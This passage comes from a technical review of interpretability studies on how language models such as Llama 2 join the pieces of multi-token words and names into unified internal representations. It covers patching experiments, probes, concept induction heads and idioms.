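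Cosine similarity ignores length, however, so the table could not show a preference for familiar pairs like the one Kamoda and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. That preference changes only the length of the copied vector. The finding that the three heads work through their values is better evidence that pair-sensitive attention plays a small part in Llama 2, at least for split words.

To test whether Layer 1 attention does the same for any two neighbouring words, Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to 1,000 sequences of two intact words, paired like "the cat" and "a cat". Because "the cat" has no single-token version, they measured alignment with the source run's own vector instead. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary word pairs and 50.8% for split words, so early attention evidently matters far more when the two tokens belong to one word. But "the cat" means little beyond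 "the" and "cat". "Social security" and "airport security" would be a better test for multi-token concepts, and it is hard to guess whether they would behave more like ordinary word pairs or split words.

Experiments on words broken into even smaller pieces provide independent evidence that early attention is necessary. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions spelled out one character per token. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B lost only 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B lost more than 30. To test whether the models rebuild the original tokens, the researchers compared the residual stream at every position with the model's embedding table and counted a token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. At the best layer, Gemma recovered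 about 96% of the tokens, Qwen just over half and Llama between 56% and 71%.

They then stopped the characters of each original token from attending to one another in the first five layers. Recovery fell in all three models and on all four sets of questions. In a related test, they blocked this attention from a given layer through the last. Accuracy dropped sharply if the block began early and much less if it began late.

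As Yang and colleagues define it, the mask also prevents each character from attending to its own position, so some of the damage may have nothing to do with exchange between characters. The experiment also doesn't show which of the five layers or which heads matter. But it uses newer models and a different intervention, and still finds that a word's pieces have to exchange information early.

### What the MLP adds

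When the last tokens differ, the Layer 1 MLP has the role that attention has in the other pairs. Attention brings the same first token to both runs, and copying the MLP's output closes about half of the gap. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention transmits the first token and the MLP combines it with the last token's embedding.

The patch alone doesn't fully establish that the MLP joins the tokens. The MLP's output depends on "od" even if it ignores "fo", so copying it brings the identity of "od" to a position that holds "lder", and that alone could push the stream towards "food". The control with an unrelated word doesn't rule this out, because that word will usually have a different last token too. A stricter control would copy the MLP's output from another word that ends in "od". If that worked as well as the output from "fo|od", the patch would be measuring the effect of the last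 token, not the joining.

A reverse patch gives some further support. Busigin and Pinter copied the MLP's output from a failing run into a working one, one layer at a time, and measured how much canonicity fell. In each of the twelve models, the drop was concentrated in a few layers, either where attention was still reading the first token or just after. If the MLP processed only the last token, there would be no particular reason for the largest drops to occur there rather than in earlier layers.

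Kaplan and colleagues had already intervened on MLPs in Llama 2 7B. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for MLP outputs at the second token that matched the embedding of the intact word better than any other embedding. On average, about 5% of layers produced such an output. Without any removal, the residual stream at the second token came to match the intact word in 85% of cases. Removing the matching outputs reduced the share to 18%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs made little difference.

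This result is partly circular, since the removed vectors were chosen for resembling the word and the test was whether the stream still resembled it. A second experiment avoids this problem by asking the model for the capitals of countries whose names were split into several tokens. The model was right 88% of the time with nothing removed, 74% after random MLP outputs were removed, and 41% after the outputs that matched the country were removed. So the rest of the model relies on something in these matching outputs.

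Kaplan and colleagues find that the MLPs start contributing around layers 3 or 4, later than Busigin and Pinter find in the same model. The difference probably comes from the method. Kaplan and colleagues count an MLP output only once it resembles an entry in the embedding table. An earlier output could already combine the tokens in a form that doesn't match any entry, and patching would still detect its effect.

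### Smooth composition or retrieval

The two teams also disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieval, in which the MLP finds the whole word in its weights and writes it to the residual stream, much as a key-value memory would. Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP applies a continuous transformation. When they scaled the output of the Layer 1 MLP, canonicity changed smoothly, without the jump one might expect if the layer either found an entry or didn't.

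Scaling the output can't decide this, because it takes place after the neurons have fired. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and output vector $v_i$, multiplying the layer's output by a factor $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha \sum_i a_i v_i = \sum_i (\alpha a_i)\, v_i$$

The scaling does not change the activations $a_i$, which are the neurons' responses to the two tokens. It only makes each neuron's output larger or smaller.

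Take the most discrete lookup possible. One neuron is fully on for "poor" and off for everything else, and it writes a vector $c$ of length 1 that stands for the word. Suppose the rest of the stream is another vector of length 1 at right angles to $c$. The cosine between the stream and $c$ is then

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

| Scaling factor $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
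| Similarity to the word | 0 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The curve is smooth even though the neuron is a perfect switch. Later layers might respond to the scaled vector with a jump, but a lookup at Layer 1 doesn't require one. Both accounts therefore predict a smooth curve.

Scaling the input would be more informative. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the first token's signal when it reaches the MLP. A neuron that computes

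$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta + 1 - 1.5)$$

where the 1 comes from the last token, stays silent until $\beta$ reaches 0.5 and then starts to rise. A linear unit would respond from the beginning. Even here, one would have to look at neurons separately. A layer has thousands of them with different thresholds, and their sum could rise smoothly although each one switches on at a definite point.

The Google DeepMind team's non-linear excess measures each neuron separately and can show whether an earlier layer had already joined the tokens. Busigin and Pinter did not measure this in Llama 2, since they patched whole components and heads but not single neurons.

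The disagreement may also be smaller than it sounds. Kaplan and colleagues call the model's store of words "soft", meaning that it combines several vectors to form a word and may hold the same word in more than one layer. Retrieval from such a store would also be gradual. Any MLP with a smooth activation function is continuous in its input, even if it has memorised each word separately. It would be more useful to know whether the layer combines any two tokens by a general rule or works only for pairs it has learned, but neither scaling nor patching known words can show this.

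### Longer words

With more than two tokens, information from the first token has further to travel. Busigin and Pinter split words into up to six tokens and used pairs in which only the first token differs. They copied the entire residual stream at the last position, after one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2 7B, that layer was Layer 2 for two tokens, Layer 5 for three and four, and Layer 6 for six. The third token moves this point about three layers later, but each token after that moves it less than one layer on average.

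The threshold depends on distance as well as length. When only the middle token of three differs, which is one position closer to the end than the first, the threshold comes at Layer 3 instead of Layer 5.

One explanation is that the middle positions act as relays, with the second token reading from the first, the third from the second, and so on. To test this, Busigin and Pinter reversed the direction of patching. In a working run, they replaced the stream at a middle position with the stream from the failing run at the same layer. Both runs have the same token in that position, so the replacement can only disrupt what the position has gathered from other positions.

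In words of five tokens, replacing any one middle position lowered canonicity at the last token, but only within a window of two or three layers. The second position mattered most at Layer 2, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each later position. These layers were the same in words of three, four or five tokens. One would expect this pattern if the signal moved along the word one position at a time.

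Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. The joint drop was larger than the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately, by a factor of 1.4 for four-token words and 1.6 for five-token words, so the relays seem to compensate for one another to some extent. This may be why extra tokens require so little additional depth.

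At least 79% of canonicity survives when the relays are replaced, which suggests that the last token gets much of what it needs directly from the first token. The relays could contribute more than the drops show, because each replacement affects only one layer and misses any signal that has already moved on.

It is also unclear what the relays pass along. A middle position might combine its own token with the first one and pass on the result, or it might pass on an unchanged copy of the first token, so that all the joining happens at the last position. Replacing the whole stream can't distinguish these possibilities because it would disrupt both equally.

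Longer words can also be harder to recover. In the character-level experiments by Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five characters or more. The effect was milder in Llama 3.2 3B, where recovery fell from 89% to 72%. In Gemma 2 9B, length made hardly any difference.

### The effect of positional encoding

In all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter studied, attention acts first and the MLP follows. The models come from eight families and range from 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. How long the process takes differs between models that represent position in different ways.

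| Positional encoding | Models | Gap closed by the end of Layer 1 | Layer at which 80% is closed: two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J 6B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B, three sizes of Pythia | 52–83% | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B1 | 51% | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned for each position | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, two sizes of OPT | 2–26% | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

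ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Like rotary embeddings, it makes relative position directly available to the heads. BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, is close to the rotary models on two-token words but among the slowest on four-token words.

Busigin and Pinter also list width, depth, number of parameters, training data, tokenizer and activation function, but the groups overlap on all of these. GPT-J and GPT-Neo are a helpful comparison because they share training data, tokenizer and activation function. GPT-J, which uses rotary embeddings, closes 80% of the gap at Layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, does so at Layer 5. But GPT-J is also more than four times as large. Models from one family are hardly independent cases, so the pattern rests on about eight comparisons rather than twelve. Nobody has trained two otherwise identical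 models to check it.

Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that a head with access to relative position can attend sharply to the previous token at Layer 1. A model with learned positions would first have to compute which position is one place back.

Kamoda and colleagues suggested that the first layer of GPT-2 Small may capture the main mechanism of detokenization, but the patching results make that less likely. In GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the residual stream at the end of Layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap. A first-layer head can therefore favour familiar pairs without contributing much to the final representation. However, GPT-2 Small was not among the twelve models tested, and because it has only 12 layers, its first layer may have to do more.

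Information may have arrived by Layer 1 even if the figure is low. The failing run still has "err" in the first position, so if later heads keep reading from that position, they bring in the wrong token again and may outweigh the patch. This probably happens in the models with learned positions, because the first token's position stays essential until somewhere between Layers 5 and 8. These models may copy the first token repeatedly over many layers instead of copying it late.

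The faster pattern probably applies to current models, since rotary embeddings have become common. But the newest of the twelve models, Gemma 2, dates from 2024, and the largest has only about 7 billion parameters.

### Predicting success from an early layer

If the outcome depends mostly on early layers, it should be possible to tell early on whether a split will work. Busigin and Pinter ranked the splits by canonicity and called the top fifth successful and the bottom fifth failed. They then took the average stream vector of each group at the layer where 80% of the gap is closed, which for two tokens in Llama 2 is Layer 2. Their probe is the direction from one average to the other:

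$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\left\|\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}\right\|}$$

The probe gives a new split a higher score the further its vector extends along $\hat d$. Separate probes reached an ROC AUC of 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on words within Wikipedia sentences. With shuffled labels, the AUC fell to chance. A probe built from isolated words reached an AUC of 0.91 on other words in sentences. Across the twelve models, AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

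These scores come from an easy version of the problem, because leaving out the middle 60% of splits removes all the doubtful cases. The probe may also detect something simpler than whether joining succeeded. Several of the failing splits that Busigin and Pinter show end in a single letter, such as "show|n" and "media|n". They kept all splits of a word together when dividing the data, but different words can still end in the same token. A probe that had learned to associate a final "n" with failure would therefore do fairly well on new words.

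The last token's identity can't fully explain the probe's score, because it is in the residual stream from the start, while the score rises over the early layers before levelling off. The rise suggests that information arrives or takes shape in those layers. A useful test would be to measure how well a probe does on splits that all end in the same token.

### One layer or five

Busigin and Pinter find that Llama 2 7B joins tokens mostly at Layer 1. In Pythia 2.8B, looking up athletes' sports required MLPs 2 to 6. These two results are easier to reconcile than they look.

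The studies measure different moments. Copying the whole residual stream at the last position shows when enough information has arrived there. The patch would also copy a first-token vector that had not yet been combined with the last token, and later layers could still join the two. The 80% threshold therefore marks when the information has arrived more than when the tokens have been joined. The studies largely agree on when the information arrives. The Google DeepMind team could replace attention with its average from layer 2 onwards and lose little accuracy. In the three Pythia models that Busigin and Pinter tested, patching the stream closes between 60% and 74% of the gap by the end of layer 1 and passes 80% at layer 3.

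The MLP results are also consistent once we account for a difference in architecture. In Llama, the Layer 1 MLP can use the output of the Layer 1 heads. In Pythia, the heads and MLP in each layer run in parallel, so MLP 2 is the first that can use that output. This may be why MLP 1 mattered little for the athletes, while cutting the connections from MLP 2 to later layers did the most damage.

Five layers is not a precise figure either. The Google DeepMind team writes that almost any layer from 4 to 15 would have worked as the end point, because the simplified model became steadily more faithful as they included more layers. They stopped at layer 6 because accuracy was already high there, not because the lookup ended.

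Part of the difference is probably real, because the tasks differ. To recover "poor" from "po" and "or", the model has to reach a representation that it also computes when it reads the word as a single token. "Michael Jordan" has no single token, and the experiment also required the model to retrieve his sport. The evidence that later MLPs work on combinations made by earlier ones comes from that harder task. In Llama 2, patching the Layer 1 MLP leaves almost half of the gap, so later MLPs could contribute there too. They may not account for all of it, because the failing token's own embedding also remains in the residual stream.

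The patches can't show whether one neuron or a group detected "food", because copying the output of an MLP layer moves the contributions of all its neurons together.

Busigin and Pinter also acknowledge that their method excludes words and names that are always several tokens long, because these have no intact version to compare with. Studying them would require a different basis for comparison or a behavioural test, such as the fact-recall test the Google DeepMind team used for athletes.

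## Whether a single representation of the concept results

Patching shows where the model combines a word's tokens, but it reveals little about the resulting representation. Busigin and Pinter relied on a comparison with an intact word, which isn't possible for "Star Wars", so researchers have tested the vector at its last token in other ways, such as checking whether the model can name the film from that vector alone. The results suggest that a vector for the whole concept often forms at the last token, usually in the first third of the layers. But the model still uses the separate tokens as well.

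### Token identities that fade

If the model replaced "Star" and "Wars" with a vector for the film, the two tokens should become harder to read from the residual stream. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For every layer, they trained separate linear probes to predict the current token, the previous token and tokens at other nearby positions. They applied the probes to the subjects of factual prompts that the model had completed correctly (5,063 prompts for Llama 2).

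At the last token of a subject, the probes' accuracy in identifying both the current token and the previous one drops quickly in the early layers. The same drop occurs at the last token of ordinary multi-token words in Wikipedia, but not at "Star" or at tokens outside the subjects. Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure and think it is a trace of the process that builds a representation of the whole word or name.

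The team found no sign that an imbalance in the probes' training text caused the drop. But a failed probe shows only that the token is no longer in the form the probe was trained to detect, so the stream could still contain the tokens in another form.

The team also turned erasure into a score, to find out which sequences a model treats as units. Let $\delta(t, i)$ be the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that the probe at token $t$ gives to the right token $i$ places away. The score adds the falls for tokens inside the sequence and subtracts those for tokens before it. For "Star Wars" it is

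$$\frac{\delta(\text{Wars},0) + \delta(\text{Wars},-1) - \delta(\text{Wars},-2) - \delta(\text{Star},-1) - \delta(\text{Star},-2)}{5}$$

If both tokens of a two-token word are completely erased and the words before them don't change, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. But "storm", a two-token word among the top sequences for Llama 2, scored 0.72. By this formula, at least 0.32 of that score must come from the preceding words becoming easier to read, so a high score doesn't measure erasure alone.

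The score also misses most multi-token words. From 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2. Of these, 45% were multi-token words or named entities, but they made up less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of about 900 sequences were words or entities. Feucht and colleagues point out that no authoritative list of a model's units exists, so some of the other sequences may be units too.

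### Repeating a word from one vector

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether Llama 2 7B distinguishes real words from invented ones. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier labelled each vector as a word or nonword according to the four most similar vectors in its training set. At the last token, its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers and reached 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%, although the tokens up to that point also often occur together. The classifier therefore seems to detect that a word is complete, not just that its tokens often occur together.

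Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the vector at a word's last token identifies the whole word. They gave the model a prompt asking it to repeat a word twice, and put that vector where the word should be. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the word's tokens 64% of the time. It reproduced some words only with vectors from other layers, and failed on 22.6% of words at every layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that those words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", their name for the set of words it can recognize beyond its tokenizer's vocabulary.

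This can be reconciled with erasure. By layer 7 of the same model, a linear probe recovers the earlier tokens poorly, but the model can still produce them. The vector may encode which word is present, and later layers may then convert that into a spelling, much as late-layer neurons complete partly written words.

A vector might also pass this test by carrying a list of the last few tokens. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this possibility with names from news text, most of which had two or three tokens. They fed the last token's vector back into the model together with a second vector, which they had trained to make the model write out the name. Without any other context, the best models in the Pythia family and Microsoft's Phi family reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. When they repeated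 the whole procedure in Phi-2 with random three-token sequences, the best result was 9%. The models evidently don't keep a list of recent tokens that works equally well for any sequence.

How often a name appears in training text mattered more than how many tokens it has. For frequent names, the last token's vector is usually enough to reproduce the name. For rarer ones it often isn't, and accuracy in Phi-2 rose from 64% to 93% when the model was also given the original sentence and could copy the name from it. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token does not in general store the whole name. However, they counted only exact matches as correct, so "New York City" would be an error if the original was "NYC". Many of the errors were close in meaning to the right name, so a vector can identify a person or place without containing enough to spell the name.

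### One entity under several names

A vector that stands for a concept should also stay similar when the name changes. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, collected vectors from the last tokens of names in five models, including Llama 2 7B. They measured whether the mentions of each entity form their own cluster. Mentions of "Georgia" the country and "Georgia" the US state should be in different clusters, while two names for the same rugby team should be in one. They gave the model each sentence twice and took the vector from the second copy, so that words after the name could help identify the entity.

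In Llama 2 7B, clustering was poor at the embedding layer and best around layers 6 to 8. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the summary score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 to 0.87 by layer 8, and the score for entities with several names rose from 0.30 to 0.81. Names with almost nothing in common remained hard to cluster, with a score of only 0.5 for a basketball team known as both "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés".

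The researchers also compressed the stream from 4,096 dimensions to 20, which lowered the clustering score by only 3%, to 0.90. Those 20 dimensions can represent more than 20 entities, because each entity can be a point in the space and doesn't need its own dimension. But the researchers used linear discriminant analysis, which chooses the dimensions that best separate the labelled entities. The result therefore shows that 20 dimensions are enough to distinguish these entities, not that the model itself uses them. A name's cluster also reflects its context, so part of the improvement across layers may come from the surrounding sentence and not from joining the name's tokens.

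### Heads that copy whole words

Attention heads that copy text provide better evidence that the model uses the vector as a unit. An ordinary induction head copies one token at a time. For example, "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If the word appears earlier in the text and the model has just written "w" again, the head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes the model more likely to write "ax" next. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy the whole word instead.

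One experiment used prompts in which a string of random tokens appears twice, followed the first time by a multi-token name. It copied each attention head's output at the end of the second string, where the name would come next, into a prompt without the earlier name. It then measured how much this raised the probability of the name's second token when the first was already supplied. A head that copies only the next token should have no effect on the token after that. The heads that raised the probability are mostly in the early to middle layers, and they tend to attend to the last token of the earlier name. When random tokens replaced the names, the largest effect was at most a third as big.

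The team called these heads concept induction heads and the ordinary ones token induction heads. They ablated each kind in Llama 2 7B by replacing the heads' outputs with an average, and gave the model lists of ten words to copy or translate.

| Task | Without concept induction heads | Without token induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | much worse | largely intact |
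| Copying random tokens | largely intact | fails |
| Copying English words | largely intact | largely intact |

With 32 token induction heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy, for example writing "my comments on his lines" for "my comments to his lines". Llama 3 8B rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single line that does the same thing. Ablating token induction heads gave less clear results in Pythia 6.9B.

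The information that concept heads copy doesn't depend on the language. The team took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama 2 was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and copied them into a run where the model was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to write the Chinese word for "child". A list of Spanish tokens is very unlikely to have this effect without further processing.

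These results show that later parts of the model can use the vector at the last token as a unit, and that the individual tokens remain in use, because the token induction heads copy them one by one from their own positions. Ablating the concept heads also hurts translation of single-token words, though less distinctly, so these heads seem to copy a word's meaning whether or not the model had to assemble it from several tokens.

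In a follow-up, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the same heads to separate a word's meaning from its written form. They added up the value-output maps of the top 80 concept heads and multiplied each word's last-token vector by the result. If meaning has a regular geometry, then

$$\text{Athens} - \text{Greece} + \text{China} \approx \text{Beijing}$$

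In Llama 2 7B, the nearest vector after this transformation was the right city 80% of the time, compared with 47% without it. The token heads worked better for changes in spelling, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" giving "dancing". Cutting the transformations down to 256 dimensions did not make the results worse. The vector at the last token therefore seems to hold at least two kinds of information about a word, which different heads extract. Many of the test words are probably single tokens in Llama 2, so the experiment is better evidence of how the model arranges word meanings than of how it forms them.

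### What damage from pooling shows

The main evidence against a single representation comes from Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*. In eight models with between 124 million and 8 billion parameters, they merged the vectors of all the tokens in a word or phrase into one, starting at different layers. They then tested whether the models could still name a word from its definition, or supply a synonym or a broader category. Performance fell substantially, especially when they merged the tokens in early and middle layers, and larger models were more sensitive. They conclude that models compose meaning gradually across their layers rather than at a particular one. They think training to predict each next token tends to make models combine tokens later.

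Averaging embeddings loses the order of the tokens, so damage in the early layers is to be expected even if a concept vector forms later. When Morand and colleagues asked a model to write out a name from the average of the name's token embeddings, the model wrote "YALIT" instead of "ITALY". *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some models, including Llama, the sum of two word pieces' vectors resembles the whole word's vector only if the model has processed both pieces in the same context.

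Damage in the middle layers is more informative, but it has more than one explanation. Suppose that the last token of "social security" already holds a perfect vector $c$ for the phrase, while the position of "social" still holds some other vector $s$. Averaging the two gives

$$\frac{c + s}{2}$$

The signal for the phrase is now half as strong and is mixed with an equal share of something else. With four tokens, the signal would fall to a quarter. Averaging can therefore do harm even when a concept vector exists, because it dilutes that vector. Morand and colleagues found an effect of this kind in Phi-2. The average of a name's token vectors was better than the last token's vector for spelling out the name, but worse for predicting a landmark's country with a linear map.

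Pooling also removes the separate tokens, which the token induction heads and other components might need. So the study is good evidence that models keep using the parts of a phrase well into their middle layers, but it doesn't rule out a concept vector. Many of the phrases in a definition are also ordinary combinations such as "a small boat", which it may not be useful for a model to represent as a unit.

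### Replacing the tokens with one vector

A fairer test would replace a word's tokens with the vector that the model forms at the last token. Kaplan and colleagues came close when they added new words to Llama 2 7B's vocabulary. For each multi-token word, they took the last token's vector from the earliest layer at which the model could repeat the word. They used linear maps fitted to the existing vocabulary to convert this vector into an input embedding and an output vector, then refined the new entries in a short training run that left the rest of the model unchanged. For comparison, they did the same with the average of the word's token embeddings. The table gives the accuracy of next-token prediction over all words.

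| Text | Original tokens | Average of token embeddings | Vector from the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Averaging the embeddings pools the tokens before the first layer, and it clearly does damage. Using the last token's vector also replaces several tokens with one, but it does almost no damage. The harm from averaging is therefore little evidence about whether a better single vector is available. Some of that harm may come from the averaged output vectors, which affect how well the model writes the new words, not how well it reads them. The researchers tested words, not phrases such as "social security", and they left out every word that the model couldn't repeat, so the result applies only to words for which a usable vector exists.

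The new vocabulary entries reduced the number of tokens the model had to process by 10.5% to 14.5%. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) develops this use of detokenization for languages whose words the tokenizer breaks into many pieces. Choosing new entries by looking inside the model gave a better trade-off between performance and input length than choosing the most frequent words. Kaplan and colleagues' way of initialising the new embeddings also beat many simpler rules in several languages, including some in non-Latin scripts. However, the reduction in tokens soon levelled off. The paper also finds that models merge pieces progressively, forming partial words before the whole one, and its own method, FragMend, uses these partial words. A long word may therefore have several representations, each covering a different part of it, rather than a single one.

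### Idioms keep both readings

Idioms are a hard case because the meaning of the whole competes with that of the parts. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang et al., 2025) studies 245 idioms that also make sense literally, mainly in Llama 3.2 1B. A typical prompt is "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A next word such as "old" or "sick" indicates that the model has taken the idiom to mean dying, while "angry" or "mad" indicates an actual kick.

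The researchers replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its average, only at the idiom's tokens. In the first few layers, this made figurative continuations less likely and literal ones more likely. For attention, the contrast was largest in layer 1, where the total probability of the figurative words fell by 0.30 and that of the literal words rose by 0.16. From layer 4 onwards, the replacement had almost no effect. Replacing the same early layers in plain paraphrases such as "He would die because he was so" generally did less damage, except in layer 0, whose MLP matters for any sentence.

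They then copied the activations of the early MLPs and of 20 selected attention heads from the idiom into a literal paraphrase. On average, this raised the probability of figurative words by 0.17 and lowered that of literal words by 0.29, though the results varied widely between idioms. Copying randomly chosen components changed almost nothing. So the early layers retrieve the meaning of the idiom as a whole, at about the depth where Llama 2 joins the pieces of a word.

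The model still keeps the idiom's literal meaning. At "because", the word after the idiom, the model's vectors resemble the figurative meaning more than the literal one after layer 4. A second route, which bypasses that word, favours the literal meaning and carries it directly to the final prediction. Keeping both meanings is useful because a later sentence may show that the text is about an actual bucket. So finding a vector for the whole idiom is no reason to think the model has discarded its parts.

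### Which neurons wrote the vector

None of these studies traces the vector back to individual neurons. Probes, clustering and vector arithmetic all work on the residual stream, which contains only the sum of the neurons' outputs. A concept induction head would copy much the same vector whether one neuron produced it, several shared neurons did, or later layers corrected a rough version from layer 1. Kaplan et al. and Oh et al. intervened on the MLPs, but they replaced or removed the output of a whole layer at a time.

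The depth at which the vector forms weakly suggests that no single neuron builds it alone. In Llama 2 7B, tokens first join at layer 1 in the patching results, but the classifier for real words keeps improving from layer 2 to layer 6, and the clusters of entities are clearest around layers 6 to 8. A single neuron in layer 1 would not produce such a gradual improvement by itself. Later neurons must add something, although they may only amplify what the first one wrote, as many neurons in gated models seem to do.
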